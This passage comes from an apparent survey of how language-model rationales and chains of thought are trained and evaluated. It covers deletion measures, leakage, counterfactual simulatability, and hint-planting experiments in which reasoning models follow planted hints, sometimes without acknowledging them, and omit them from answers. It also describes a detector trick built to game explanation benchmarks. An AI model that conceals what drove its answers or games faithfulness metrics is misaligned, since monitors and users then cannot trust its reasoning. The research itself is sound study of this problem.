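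The starting model tended to predict reference answers better after shorter rationales, which would explain why training shortened them. The rationales grew back on MATH but not on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues could keep them long with penalties, but this made predictions worse. The model may be able to reason as it writes a proof, so that a separate rationale adds little.

Tang and colleagues had a better result with proofs. JEPO eventually predicted proofs better than direct training did, but it trained for about ten times as long as the models in the table. The rationales tended to be outlines. Much of the improvement depended on the step that trains the model to write the proof itself, and without that step the predictions stopped improving at a worse level.

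### Using the answer to guide the reasoning

On hard questions, a model that sees only the question may never write a useful rationale for the reward to reinforce. In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model see the correct answer when it writes about half of the training rationales. The reward is the log-probability of the correct answer after the rationale, and both kinds of rationale train the same model.

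At test time the model sees only the question, so a penalty discourages text that it would be unlikely to write without seeing the answer. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of an equal mix of the model's word distributions with and without the answer from the distribution without it. Suppose that at some point the model would write the answer with probability 1 if it had seen it, but with probability 0.01 if it had seen only the question. The mix gives the answer a probability of 0.505, and the penalty at that word is 1.64 nats.

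Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 50.2% after training on non-mathematical questions. With the same data and settings, RLPR reached 47.9%, VeriFree 47.1% and a method based on JEPO's bound 46.5%. Three other Qwen models gained between 5.4 and 14.0 points. Showing the answer for half of the rationales worked best, and showing it for 90% worked better than showing it for 10%.

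By contrast, Lee and colleagues' student lost 16 points after imitating rationales written with the answer in view. Their student copied every correct rationale, whereas Wen and colleagues' model also learns from its own unaided attempts, and the penalty limits what it can take from the answer. Wen and colleagues did not count pasted answers in their main experiments, so higher accuracy is the only evidence that the penalty works.

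*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) instead uses the answer to adjust how much credit each word in a rationale gets. The model writes every rationale from the question alone, and its reward is the log-probability of the correct answer. The method then compares each word's probability when the prompt includes the answer with its probability under the original model without the answer, and gives extra credit to words that the answer makes more likely. In the main setting, this adjustment can change a word's credit by at most 10%.

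The table gives average accuracy for a Qwen2.5 model on seven mathematics and science tests and four general ones.

| Training | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| 1 or 0 for the answer | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Log-probability with word-level credit | 34.0% | 37.0% |

About half of the 2.5-point gain in the first column comes from AMC23, a competition test with only 40 questions, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. Without limits on the adjustment, the general score fell to 34.3%, below the score with no adjustment.

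The word-level signal may also favour the wrong words. If a rationale states the answer outright, the answer word might have a probability of 0.9 when the prompt includes the answer and 0.02 when it doesn't, a much larger difference than most words in a derivation would show. Piao and Park acknowledge that the signal may follow "answer-revealing cues". The 10% limit only reduces this problem.

### A rationale that merely states the answer

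All of these rewards measure whether a text helps the model reach the answer, not whether it explains the answer. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the question asks which value of *c* gives a circle a radius of 1. The rationale completes the square, finds that 34 − *c* must equal 1, and concludes that *c* is 33. Once the model has written that conclusion, it will almost certainly repeat it as its answer, so a rationale consisting only of "*c* = 33" would earn nearly the same reward.

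A model that sees only the question has to work out or guess the answer before it can state it, so a rationale that only states the answer is not a way to cheat on accuracy. But if the model can find the answer without writing out a derivation, the reward does not favour writing one. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that 0-or-1 rewards have a related effect, because guessing an answer and then checking it earns the same reward as deriving it.

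RLPR subtracts the score that the answer gets with no rationale, but this offers less protection than it seems to. Training compares rationales for the same question, and subtracting the same number from each leaves their differences unchanged. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.9, even a perfect rationale earns only 0.1, but the other rationales also lose 0.9. The subtraction matters only when a rationale does worse than none, because RLPR then raises its reward to zero.

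Yu and colleagues used the safeguard with the most direct test. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave an extra reward if the reasoning still led another model to the same answer. For example, "*c* = 33" would become "*c* =", which is useless without the question. The deletion works by exact match, so it would miss "thirty-three". The reward also depends only on whether the other model's answers before and after the deletion agree, so it can favour clear reasoning towards a wrong answer.

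They also tried rewarding the model for how much cutting its reasoning short affects its answer, the measure from their 40-task experiment. If the model's answer is already fixed at 33 before it writes anything, cutting the reasoning changes little and the reward is close to zero. Training with either reward generally improved both measures and kept accuracy about the same. Reasoning that scored higher on the two measures also contained more concrete steps and calculations. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the model had almost no correct answers before training.

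*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them more easily, and explicitly penalises rewrites that leak the answer. The rewriter earns a reward when the solver is right, but loses part of it if a judge model can predict the correct answer much more easily from the rewritten question than from the original. This penalty works for questions, which should not contain their answers. Applied to rationales, it would punish the property that VeriFree rewards, since a sound derivation also makes its answer easy to predict.

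## Evaluating rationales without a reference

Without a reference rationale, an evaluator can still check whether the prediction depends on the rationale, whether the rationale contains a reason, and whether that reason is good. The order of these checks matters because a persuasive explanation is of little use if the model's answer never depended on it.

### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

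For a rationale made of selected words, the usual test deletes words and measures how the model's confidence changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard measures. Let *m* be the probability the model gives to its original prediction, *x* the full text and *r* the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

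where *x* ∖ *r* is the text without the rationale. Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence is 0.40 without the rationale and 0.85 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency 0.05. Both are good results, since high comprehensiveness means that the model needed these words, and sufficiency near zero means that it needed little else. Sun, who still used both measures in 2026, takes differences of log probabilities instead, which gives 0.81 and 0.06 here.

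Low comprehensiveness is harder to interpret. If a review praises the film in five places and the rationale covers one of them, deleting that passage may leave the confidence at 0.88 even if the model used it. Confidence often stays high after a deletion. In the film-review experiments of *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, the model's average confidence was still 77.7% after the top-scoring 10% of words were deleted.

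Many methods give each word an importance score instead of selecting words outright. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. The table shows their scores for one classifier of film reviews. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Agreement with human marks is the area under a precision-recall curve, so higher is better.

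| Source of the scores | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people and LIME did best on the deletion tests, so plausibility and faithfulness give different rankings here. But LIME has an advantage on these tests because it computes its scores in a similar way, by altering the text and observing the output. The method of Brinner and Zarrieß, described earlier, has a similar advantage because it trains its masks on almost the same two quantities that the tests measure.

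The random row is essential for interpreting the others. A comprehensiveness of 0.129 is more than twice what random deletion achieves on the same model, though it sounds small. Scores from different models can't be compared like this. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured sufficiency for human rationales on six datasets with four models. With the same rationales, BERT's averages were positive overall, while those of ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, were negative.

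A negative sufficiency value means the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. In one example from Kamp and colleagues, the words "the greatest family-oriented" made a model more confident of a positive verdict than the full sentence did. They conclude that sufficiency mostly measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction. They also tested whether rationales with good sufficiency scores were easier for a model to identify or more helpful in training, and found that they were neither.

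These two measures are uninformative for a model whose predictor sees only the selected words. Its sufficiency score is zero by design, even if the model selects only a full stop that encodes the label. DeYoung and colleagues therefore did not report the measures for such models.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Deleting words produces fragments that no reviewer would write, so a model's confidence may fall because the input is strange rather than because it lacks evidence. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that there is a problem but reject this explanation of it. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the words is clearly what caused the fall.

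A model's response to a fragment may not come from what it learned from data. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol. Every comparison then depends on the model's output for the mask symbol, which never occurred in this training. That output reflects the random starting weights and the settings of the training run. Readers expect an importance score to show what the model learned from data, but a score computed this way partly reflects those weights and settings.

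They address this by including such fragments in training. Each text appears twice in its batch with the same label, once in full and once with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words kept. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same requirement in its definition of faithfulness. An importance score must predict the effect of altering the input, and the alterations must be of a kind the model was trained on.

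Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy. It also changes the model, so an evaluator who retrains a finished classifier to test it learns about the new classifier rather than the original. For a model already in use, it is more practical to report the deletion scores beside those of random deletions of the same length, which produce equally unusual inputs. This comparison may still be unfair if the methods being tested remove different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting for the expected loss.

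A model can also exploit how unusual partial inputs are. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* adds a detector that recognises whether the input is a full text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed. Full texts go to the original classifier, so their predictions and rationales stay the same. The system outputs a confidence of 1 for a rationale alone and 0 for a text with its rationale removed. In the worked example, this would move comprehensiveness from 0.50 to 0.90 and sufficiency from 0.05 to −0.10.

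On film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89. It raised the score of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick. The experiment shows what could happen if developers trained models to score well on these measures, though nobody is likely to build such a detector by accident.

Deletion is an even weaker test when the output is a paragraph. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the source sentences that supposedly led a language model to write a statement, then checks whether the model's new text still entails that statement. Removing them had a limited effect with every method tested, because a language model can write plausible text from memory.

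### Noise and shared evidence in free text

The simplest ablation for a free-text rationale is to blank the text and measure how much accuracy drops, as Latcinnik and Berant did in 2020. This only works if the predictor takes the rationale as input, which a model that outputs its answer before its explanation does not. Wiegreffe and colleagues designed two tests for such models and applied them to T5 models trained to write a label followed by an explanation.

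The first test adds random noise to the numerical representation of the input. If the label and the explanation come from the same process, both should get worse at about the same noise level. For the hamburger question from the first section, the model kept the answer "have fun" and a sensible explanation at noise variances up to 15, but produced neither at 20. Across the three-choice questions, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the explanations were least useful at 20.

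The second test checks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. The experimenters use gradients to rank the words by their influence on the label, and separately by their influence on the explanation. They then mask the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words in one ranking, retrain the model on the masked texts and measure the other output. Compared with masking random words, masking the words that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more, and masking the words that mattered for the label damaged the explanations more. Retraining prevents the masked texts from being unfamiliar to the model, but it means testing a new model each time.

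A model could pass both tests even if its explanations were made up. These models write the label first and build the explanation on it, so the two would tend to fail together anyway. "Hamburger" and "friends" are also likely to matter for anything a model writes about that question. One useful control would be a model that outputs a label and a paraphrase of the question. If those two outputs broke down together just as closely, an evaluator could learn little about explanations from the tests.

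Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because an explanation that stays the same when the label flips can hardly describe how the model chose the label.

### Planting a hint

For chains of thought, the most common test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

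Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights acknowledge hints that change their answers, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. He reports that in an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In Young's own 41,832 runs, text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

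These figures depend heavily on the judging method. The 69.7% comes from Claude Sonnet 4 judging whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure gave 82.6%. It first searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
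|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor row has the widest gap. Models nearly always mention the professor, but a text can mention the professor in passing and then present an independent-looking argument. The phrase search still counts that text as honest. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the phrase search and seventh with Claude.

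The wording of the hint also affects how often models acknowledge it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the earlier test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little on its own, but it is useful for comparing models tested under the same set-up.

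Young also searched for hint-related words in the reasoning and in the final answer shown to the user. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He interprets the gap as suppression, though any brief answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would rarely learn about the hint.

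Shorter reasoning seems to make models less consistent. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with planted cues, such as a claim that everyone else chose A. Telling the models to skip their reasoning or keep it within a length limit made them more inconsistent, including in what they disclosed about the reasons for their answers.

These experiments all share a weakness. A model whose answer varies between two options may choose the hinted one by chance, and a rationale that doesn't mention the hint is then accurate. Asking the question several times without the hint would show how often the model chooses that option anyway.

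### Measures that need no hint

A hint test covers only the influences the experimenter thought of planting. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes more general measures based on three properties. Reasoning is sufficient if another model can determine the answer from it, complete if the prompt adds no further information about the answer, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

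To check the measures, the paper used graduate-level science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. A good measure should therefore give Qwen3-8B a higher faithfulness score, without using these judgements.

Two kinds of measure ranked the models correctly. An outside model was more certain of the answer after reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning than after reading the other model's. Qwen3-8B's answers were also more sensitive to the reasoning and less sensitive to the prompt, as measured by gradients. But the measure most like comprehensiveness, which hides the reasoning and records how far the answer probabilities move, ranked the two models in the wrong order.

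The hint may explain this reversal. It stays in the prompt when the reasoning is removed, so a model that openly follows the hint can give the same answer without any reasoning. Its reasoning then looks unnecessary, even though it disclosed the use of the hint. With only two models to rank, a worthless measure would get the order right half the time, so the successes are weak evidence for the other measures. The removal test's failure is more useful because it shows that such a test can penalise a model for disclosing what influenced its answer.

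### Whether a text that omits the hint can be faithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments misclassify incomplete texts as unfaithful, since any readable account of a model's computation must leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small language models, where the hint test classified at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful for every dataset and hint type. They then applied other tests to the same texts.

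One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% with one model and hint type. Another test trained the model to forget a single reasoning step, then checked whether its direct answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The second test is lenient because it counts a whole text as faithful if even one step is influential.

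They also sampled many texts for each question. If *c* out of *n* samples mention the hint, the chance that a random set of *k* includes at least one mention is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When gemma-3-4b was given a hint from a professor, the chance that at least one of *k* texts mentioned the hint reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava regard the steady rise with *k* as a sign that the model's texts are incomplete. But this chance rises with *k* for any model that mentions the hint occasionally. If 5 of 100 texts mention it, the result at *k* = 16 is 0.59, but a user, who normally reads one text, would see the hint mentioned only 5% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curves stayed nearly flat for hints in metadata or in visual markers, so the type of hint must matter. A mention rate close to zero would also produce flat curves.

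Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted option given a question *x* and a reasoning text *c*, and let the subscript *h* mark versions produced with the hint:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

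Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.10 given the plain question and the reasoning the model wrote for it. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

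A large indirect effect rules out the view that the reasoning was merely added after the decision, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. A text that invents scientific grounds for the professor's option would have a large indirect effect because its false argument is persuasive. The answer depends on that text, but the text omits a critical cause, so it meets only one of Barez and colleagues' two conditions for faithfulness.

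The disagreement is largely about which condition matters. The mediation test is needed to find out whether editing the reasoning would change the answer. But if people rely on the reasoning to reveal bias or cheating, the model needs to mention the hint, and incomplete reasoning is as bad as false reasoning for that purpose.

### Text that gives away the answer

A rationale can pass the dependence tests and still contain no reason. If an observer who sees only the hamburger question gives "have fun" a probability of 0.60, adding "They want to have fun" might raise this to 0.99, while adding the crowd worker's "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" might raise it to 0.85. Simple simulatability would then score the first rationale higher because it leaks the label.

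Leakage-adjusted simulatability, introduced by Hase, Zhang and colleagues in 2020, separates the examples into two groups. In one, an observer can identify the model's output from the rationale alone. In the other, the observer cannot. The score is the average of the gains in the two groups, each with equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

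Suppose an observer correctly guesses the outputs of each of two models on 60 of 100 questions without seeing rationales. Model A leaks the label in 90 of its rationales. When the observer sees the rationales, correct guesses rise from 54 to 90 in the leaking group and fall from 6 to 5 in the other. Model B leaks the label in 50 rationales, and correct guesses rise from 30 to 48 in the leaking group and from 30 to 40 in the other. The unadjusted gain is 35 points for A and 28 for B. The adjusted score averages the percentage-point changes in the two groups, which gives (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 for A and (36 + 20) / 2 = 28 for B.

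The equal weights give a few examples too much influence when almost every rationale leaks, as the human explanations in e-SNLI do. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that those explanations leak 97.67% of the time. If a model's explanations leaked at the same rate, the ones that didn't leak, about 230 of the 9,824 test examples, would determine half of the score.

Two later measures score each rationale separately. REV, from 2022, starts with an empty rationale that only joins the question and the answer, such as "People eating a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun". It measures how much the real rationale adds to this sentence by the difference in the label's log probability. RORA, from 2024, uses a small model to find the words that reveal the label. It then creates versions of the rationales with those words changed and trains an observer to predict the label without relying on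 those words.

The table applies the three approaches to the two texts, with invented probabilities. In the REV row, the assumed probability of "have fun" is 0.95 with either the empty rationale or the leaking text, and 0.98 with the informative text. In the RORA row, the trained observer is assumed to gain nothing from the leaking text and to go from 0.60 to 0.80 with the informative one.

| Gain in log probability | "They want to have fun" | "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" |
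|---|---|---|
| Simple gain over the question | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| REV | 0 | 0.03 |
| RORA | 0 | 0.29 |

Both measures rank the informative text higher. Its REV score can only be slightly higher, because REV's observer is already given the answer. RORA depends on correctly identifying the words that leak the answer. Here "good time" is nearly a synonym of "have fun", and a method that treats it as a leak would discard the point of the explanation.

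Which label the observer has to guess also matters. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much a rationale helped a trained model guess the correct answer rather than their own model's output, because that output became unusable under heavy noise. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with a model that saw only the question.

| Source of the rationale | e-SNLI | CommonsenseQA, three choices | CommonsenseQA, five choices |
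|---|---|---|---|
| People | +7.77 | +21.26 | +19.09 |
| Model that outputs label and rationale | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| Generator trained without labels | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

The generated rationales made the observer less accurate, but part of that loss may come from rationales that faithfully explain wrong answers. If the model answers "indigestion" when the correct answer is "have fun", a faithful explanation will mislead an observer who is trying to find the correct answer. Scoring the observer against correct answers therefore mixes the quality of the explanations with the accuracy of the model. Having the observer guess the model's own output avoids this. The next section covers a stricter version, in which the observer predicts the model's outputs on altered inputs.

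### People as judges

People have to judge whether a reason is good, and they do not always agree. DeYoung and colleagues had several annotators mark the evidence in the same documents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average kappa was lowest, at 0.62, for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and for commonsense questions, and highest, at 0.85, for fact-checking.

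Those levels set a practical limit on overlap scores. On the yes-or-no questions, an individual annotator's overlap with the majority had an F1 of only 0.617, so a model that scored 0.60 would be about as close to the majority as one person is. Even the 0.617 is somewhat inflated, because each annotator's marks helped to form the majority.

Comparing words with a reference makes even less sense for free-text rationales. Wiegreffe and colleagues do not report BLEU because one answer can have many valid explanations and because such scores correlate poorly with human judgements. Automatically collected references are worse. Brahman and colleagues found that the model with the higher overlap wrote almost no explanatory rationales.

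Ratings without a reference are slow to collect, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to judge. Agreement with human annotations can overstate how well this works. Zaman and Srivastava's judge, which decided whether a text acknowledged the hint, agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures would fit a sample in which about 16 texts in 100 acknowledge the hint and the judge finds 5 of them, misses 11 and wrongly flags 9 others. In that sample, a judge that always answered "no" would agree 84% of the time. To reduce the effect of these errors, Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

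### A test on 19 unfamiliar datasets

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested free-text explanations at large scale where no references exist. They trained two language models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to output a label and an explanation, using either e-SNLI, which has human-written explanations, or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. They varied the number of training examples from one per label to the full dataset and tried several ways of choosing them, training 704 models in total.

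They then tested the models on 19 datasets not used in this training. Nine were for natural language inference, six for fact-checking, and four for detecting false statements in machine-written summaries. The datasets include labels for checking the models' predictions but nothing for checking their explanations.

The human study used 13 models and one dataset of each kind, with 15 correctly answered examples for each label, for a total of 1,560 explanations. Three crowd workers rated each explanation, and 468 workers took part overall. They saw the texts, the correct label and the explanation, and judged whether the explanation justified the label. "Yes" counted as 1, "weakly yes" as 2/3, "weakly no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Because the sample included only correct answers, the ratings do not measure how convincingly the models explain their mistakes.

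The researchers compared these ratings with four automatic scores. The Acceptability score, which ranges from 0 to 1, comes from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on human judgements of explanations for SNLI. The other three come from general-purpose judges built on Llama models, which write an analysis before giving a score. One of them, TIGERScore, counts errors, so it correlates negatively with human ratings.

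| Automatic score | Inference (SICK) | Fact-checking (VitaminC) | Summaries (XSUM) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 0.466 | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.484 |
| Themis | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.326 | 0.387 |
| TIGERScore | −0.220 | −0.263 | −0.216 | −0.219 |
| Auto-J | −0.011 | 0.163 | 0.223 | 0.123 |

These are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two sets of scores. The specialised score did best on every dataset, including two that differ substantially from its training data. Still, a correlation of 0.484 is moderate, enough to detect a large difference between groups of explanations but not to decide whether a particular explanation is acceptable.

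Rankings of whole models show the same limits. People and the Acceptability score agreed on the two worst of the 13 models. But people rated T5 trained on all of e-FEVER and OLMo trained on 128 e-SNLI examples per label about equally (averages of 0.653 and 0.643), while the Acceptability score put OLMo far ahead (0.491 to T5's 0.309). One reason may be that the score was trained on SNLI and so favours explanations in that style, a possibility Yang and colleagues raise.

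They checked for another form of circularity. Some of their models had learned from examples selected with a smaller version of the Acceptability model, which might have inflated their scores from the larger one. Selecting the examples with Themis instead gave almost the same average Acceptability score, 0.303 compared with 0.307, so this particular worry seems unfounded.

Across all 19 datasets, T5 trained on all of e-SNLI had the highest average Acceptability score, 0.343. Its average was 0.444 on inference, 0.289 on fact-checking and 0.196 on summaries, where the source documents are longest. A few examples often worked about as well as the full dataset. T5 trained on 64 e-SNLI examples per label, chosen for quality and variety, received a human rating of 0.679, compared with 0.678 for T5 trained on all of e-SNLI. OLMo did worse with the full dataset; its rating was 0.408, compared with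 0.643 when it was trained on 128 examples per label.

Yang and colleagues also report that models that predicted labels more accurately tended to write better explanations. Part of this relationship comes from the scoring procedure, which gives the Acceptability model the correct label rather than the evaluated model's prediction, so an explanation that argues clearly for a wrong prediction should receive a low score. To separate explanation quality from label accuracy, an evaluator can score each explanation against the predicted label, or compare models only on questions that all of them answered correctly.

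## Training explanations to predict the model's behaviour

A good explanation of one answer should also help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. They test it in four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenter changes the question. The changed version is the counterfactual.
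3. An observer, also called a simulator, predicts the model's answer to the changed question, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model answers the changed question, and the experimenter compares its answer with both predictions.

Suppose a model reads a description of a man in his forties and answers that he has heart disease. It explains that the deciding sign was a flat ST segment, part of the heart's electrical trace. Without this explanation, the observer assumes the answer will stay the same. The answers below are invented.

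| Change to the patient | Model's answer | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged over 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High cholesterol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising ST segment | No | Yes | No |
| Rising ST segment, aged over 60 | No | Yes | No |
| Female | No | Yes | Yes |

The explanation raises the number of correct predictions from two to four out of five. It fails on the last row because it left out the patient's sex, which also affected the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

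$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} = 0.67$$

where *A* is the observer's accuracy.

This test can supply a training signal without human rationales, because it compares the observer's prediction with the model's own answer to the changed question. Getting that answer takes one more run of the model and doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis. An explanation that only repeats the first answer earns little, since the observer already has that answer. But a model that diagnoses patients badly still scores well if it explains its criteria accurately, so the signal cannot replace rewards for correct answers.

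Models already give partly useful explanations without such training. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and moral dilemmas. Most of the changed questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features. With five language models as observers, the average normalised gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the 18 models. But 5–15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

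### Rewarding reasoning that discloses a cue

Hase and Potts (2026) turned the test into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In their main experiments, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and the changed question omits it. The model answers both questions. A simulator then reads the original question and the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the model answered without the cue.

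If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. A second prediction, made without the reasoning, shows whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, which affects the example's weight. The training data also include the model's existing answers to changed questions, which helps keep its behaviour stable. The model may still defer to professors, as long as its reasoning discloses this.

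The main score combines how often the simulator detects a cue's influence with how often it correctly reports no influence:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

A simulator that detects half of the influenced answers and raises no false alarms scores 71%. One that always reports influence scores zero.

For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, false alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not just learned to report every cue as an influence. On MMLU, the score after training was 35 points higher than the best result from changing the model's reasoning effort. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, it was 25 points higher than with the best prompt that asked for faithful reasoning.

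In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's doughnut was wrong and says she thinks it was not. Before training, the model noted her opinion and answered that the act was not wrong, but it justified this by moral standards and did not say that her opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. This admission is useful to a monitor, but training may have changed how the model reaches its answer rather than taught it to describe the old process.

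The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote more varied counterfactuals, for instance by changing "most" to "least". Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points. The benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on logic and 3.0 on one set of ethics questions. On everyday ethics and law, predictions made without the reasoning also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but its reasoning had not become more helpful. There was no improvement on MMLU.

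Training did not transfer between planted cues and these varied questions in either direction. Training on planted cues also transferred poorly to cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

### Changing the explanation, the behaviour or both

If a model's explanation and behaviour disagree, training can change either. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tested both directions. Their explanations describe how the model handles a whole class of requests, such as those that involve discrimination. The model writes this rule in one context and responds to a particular request in another, without seeing the rule. A scoring function φ measures how well the two agree, and reinforcement learning raises the agreement:

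$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(e, b)\left(\lambda \log p(b \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\log p(e \mid x_{\text{meta}})\right)\right]$$

Here *e* is the explanation, *b* the behaviour, *x* the request and *x*<sub>meta</sub> the question about how the model handles such requests. Setting λ to 0 trains only the explanation, setting it to 1 trains only the behaviour, and setting it to 0.5 trains both.

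The first experiment used 100 imaginary coins with different chances of landing heads. The model learned to generate flips for each coin and then had to state the coin's bias. The reward was the log-likelihood of its own flips under the stated bias. If it generated seven heads in ten flips, the reward was −6.1 for stating a bias of 0.7, −6.9 for 0.5 and −7.6 for 0.9.

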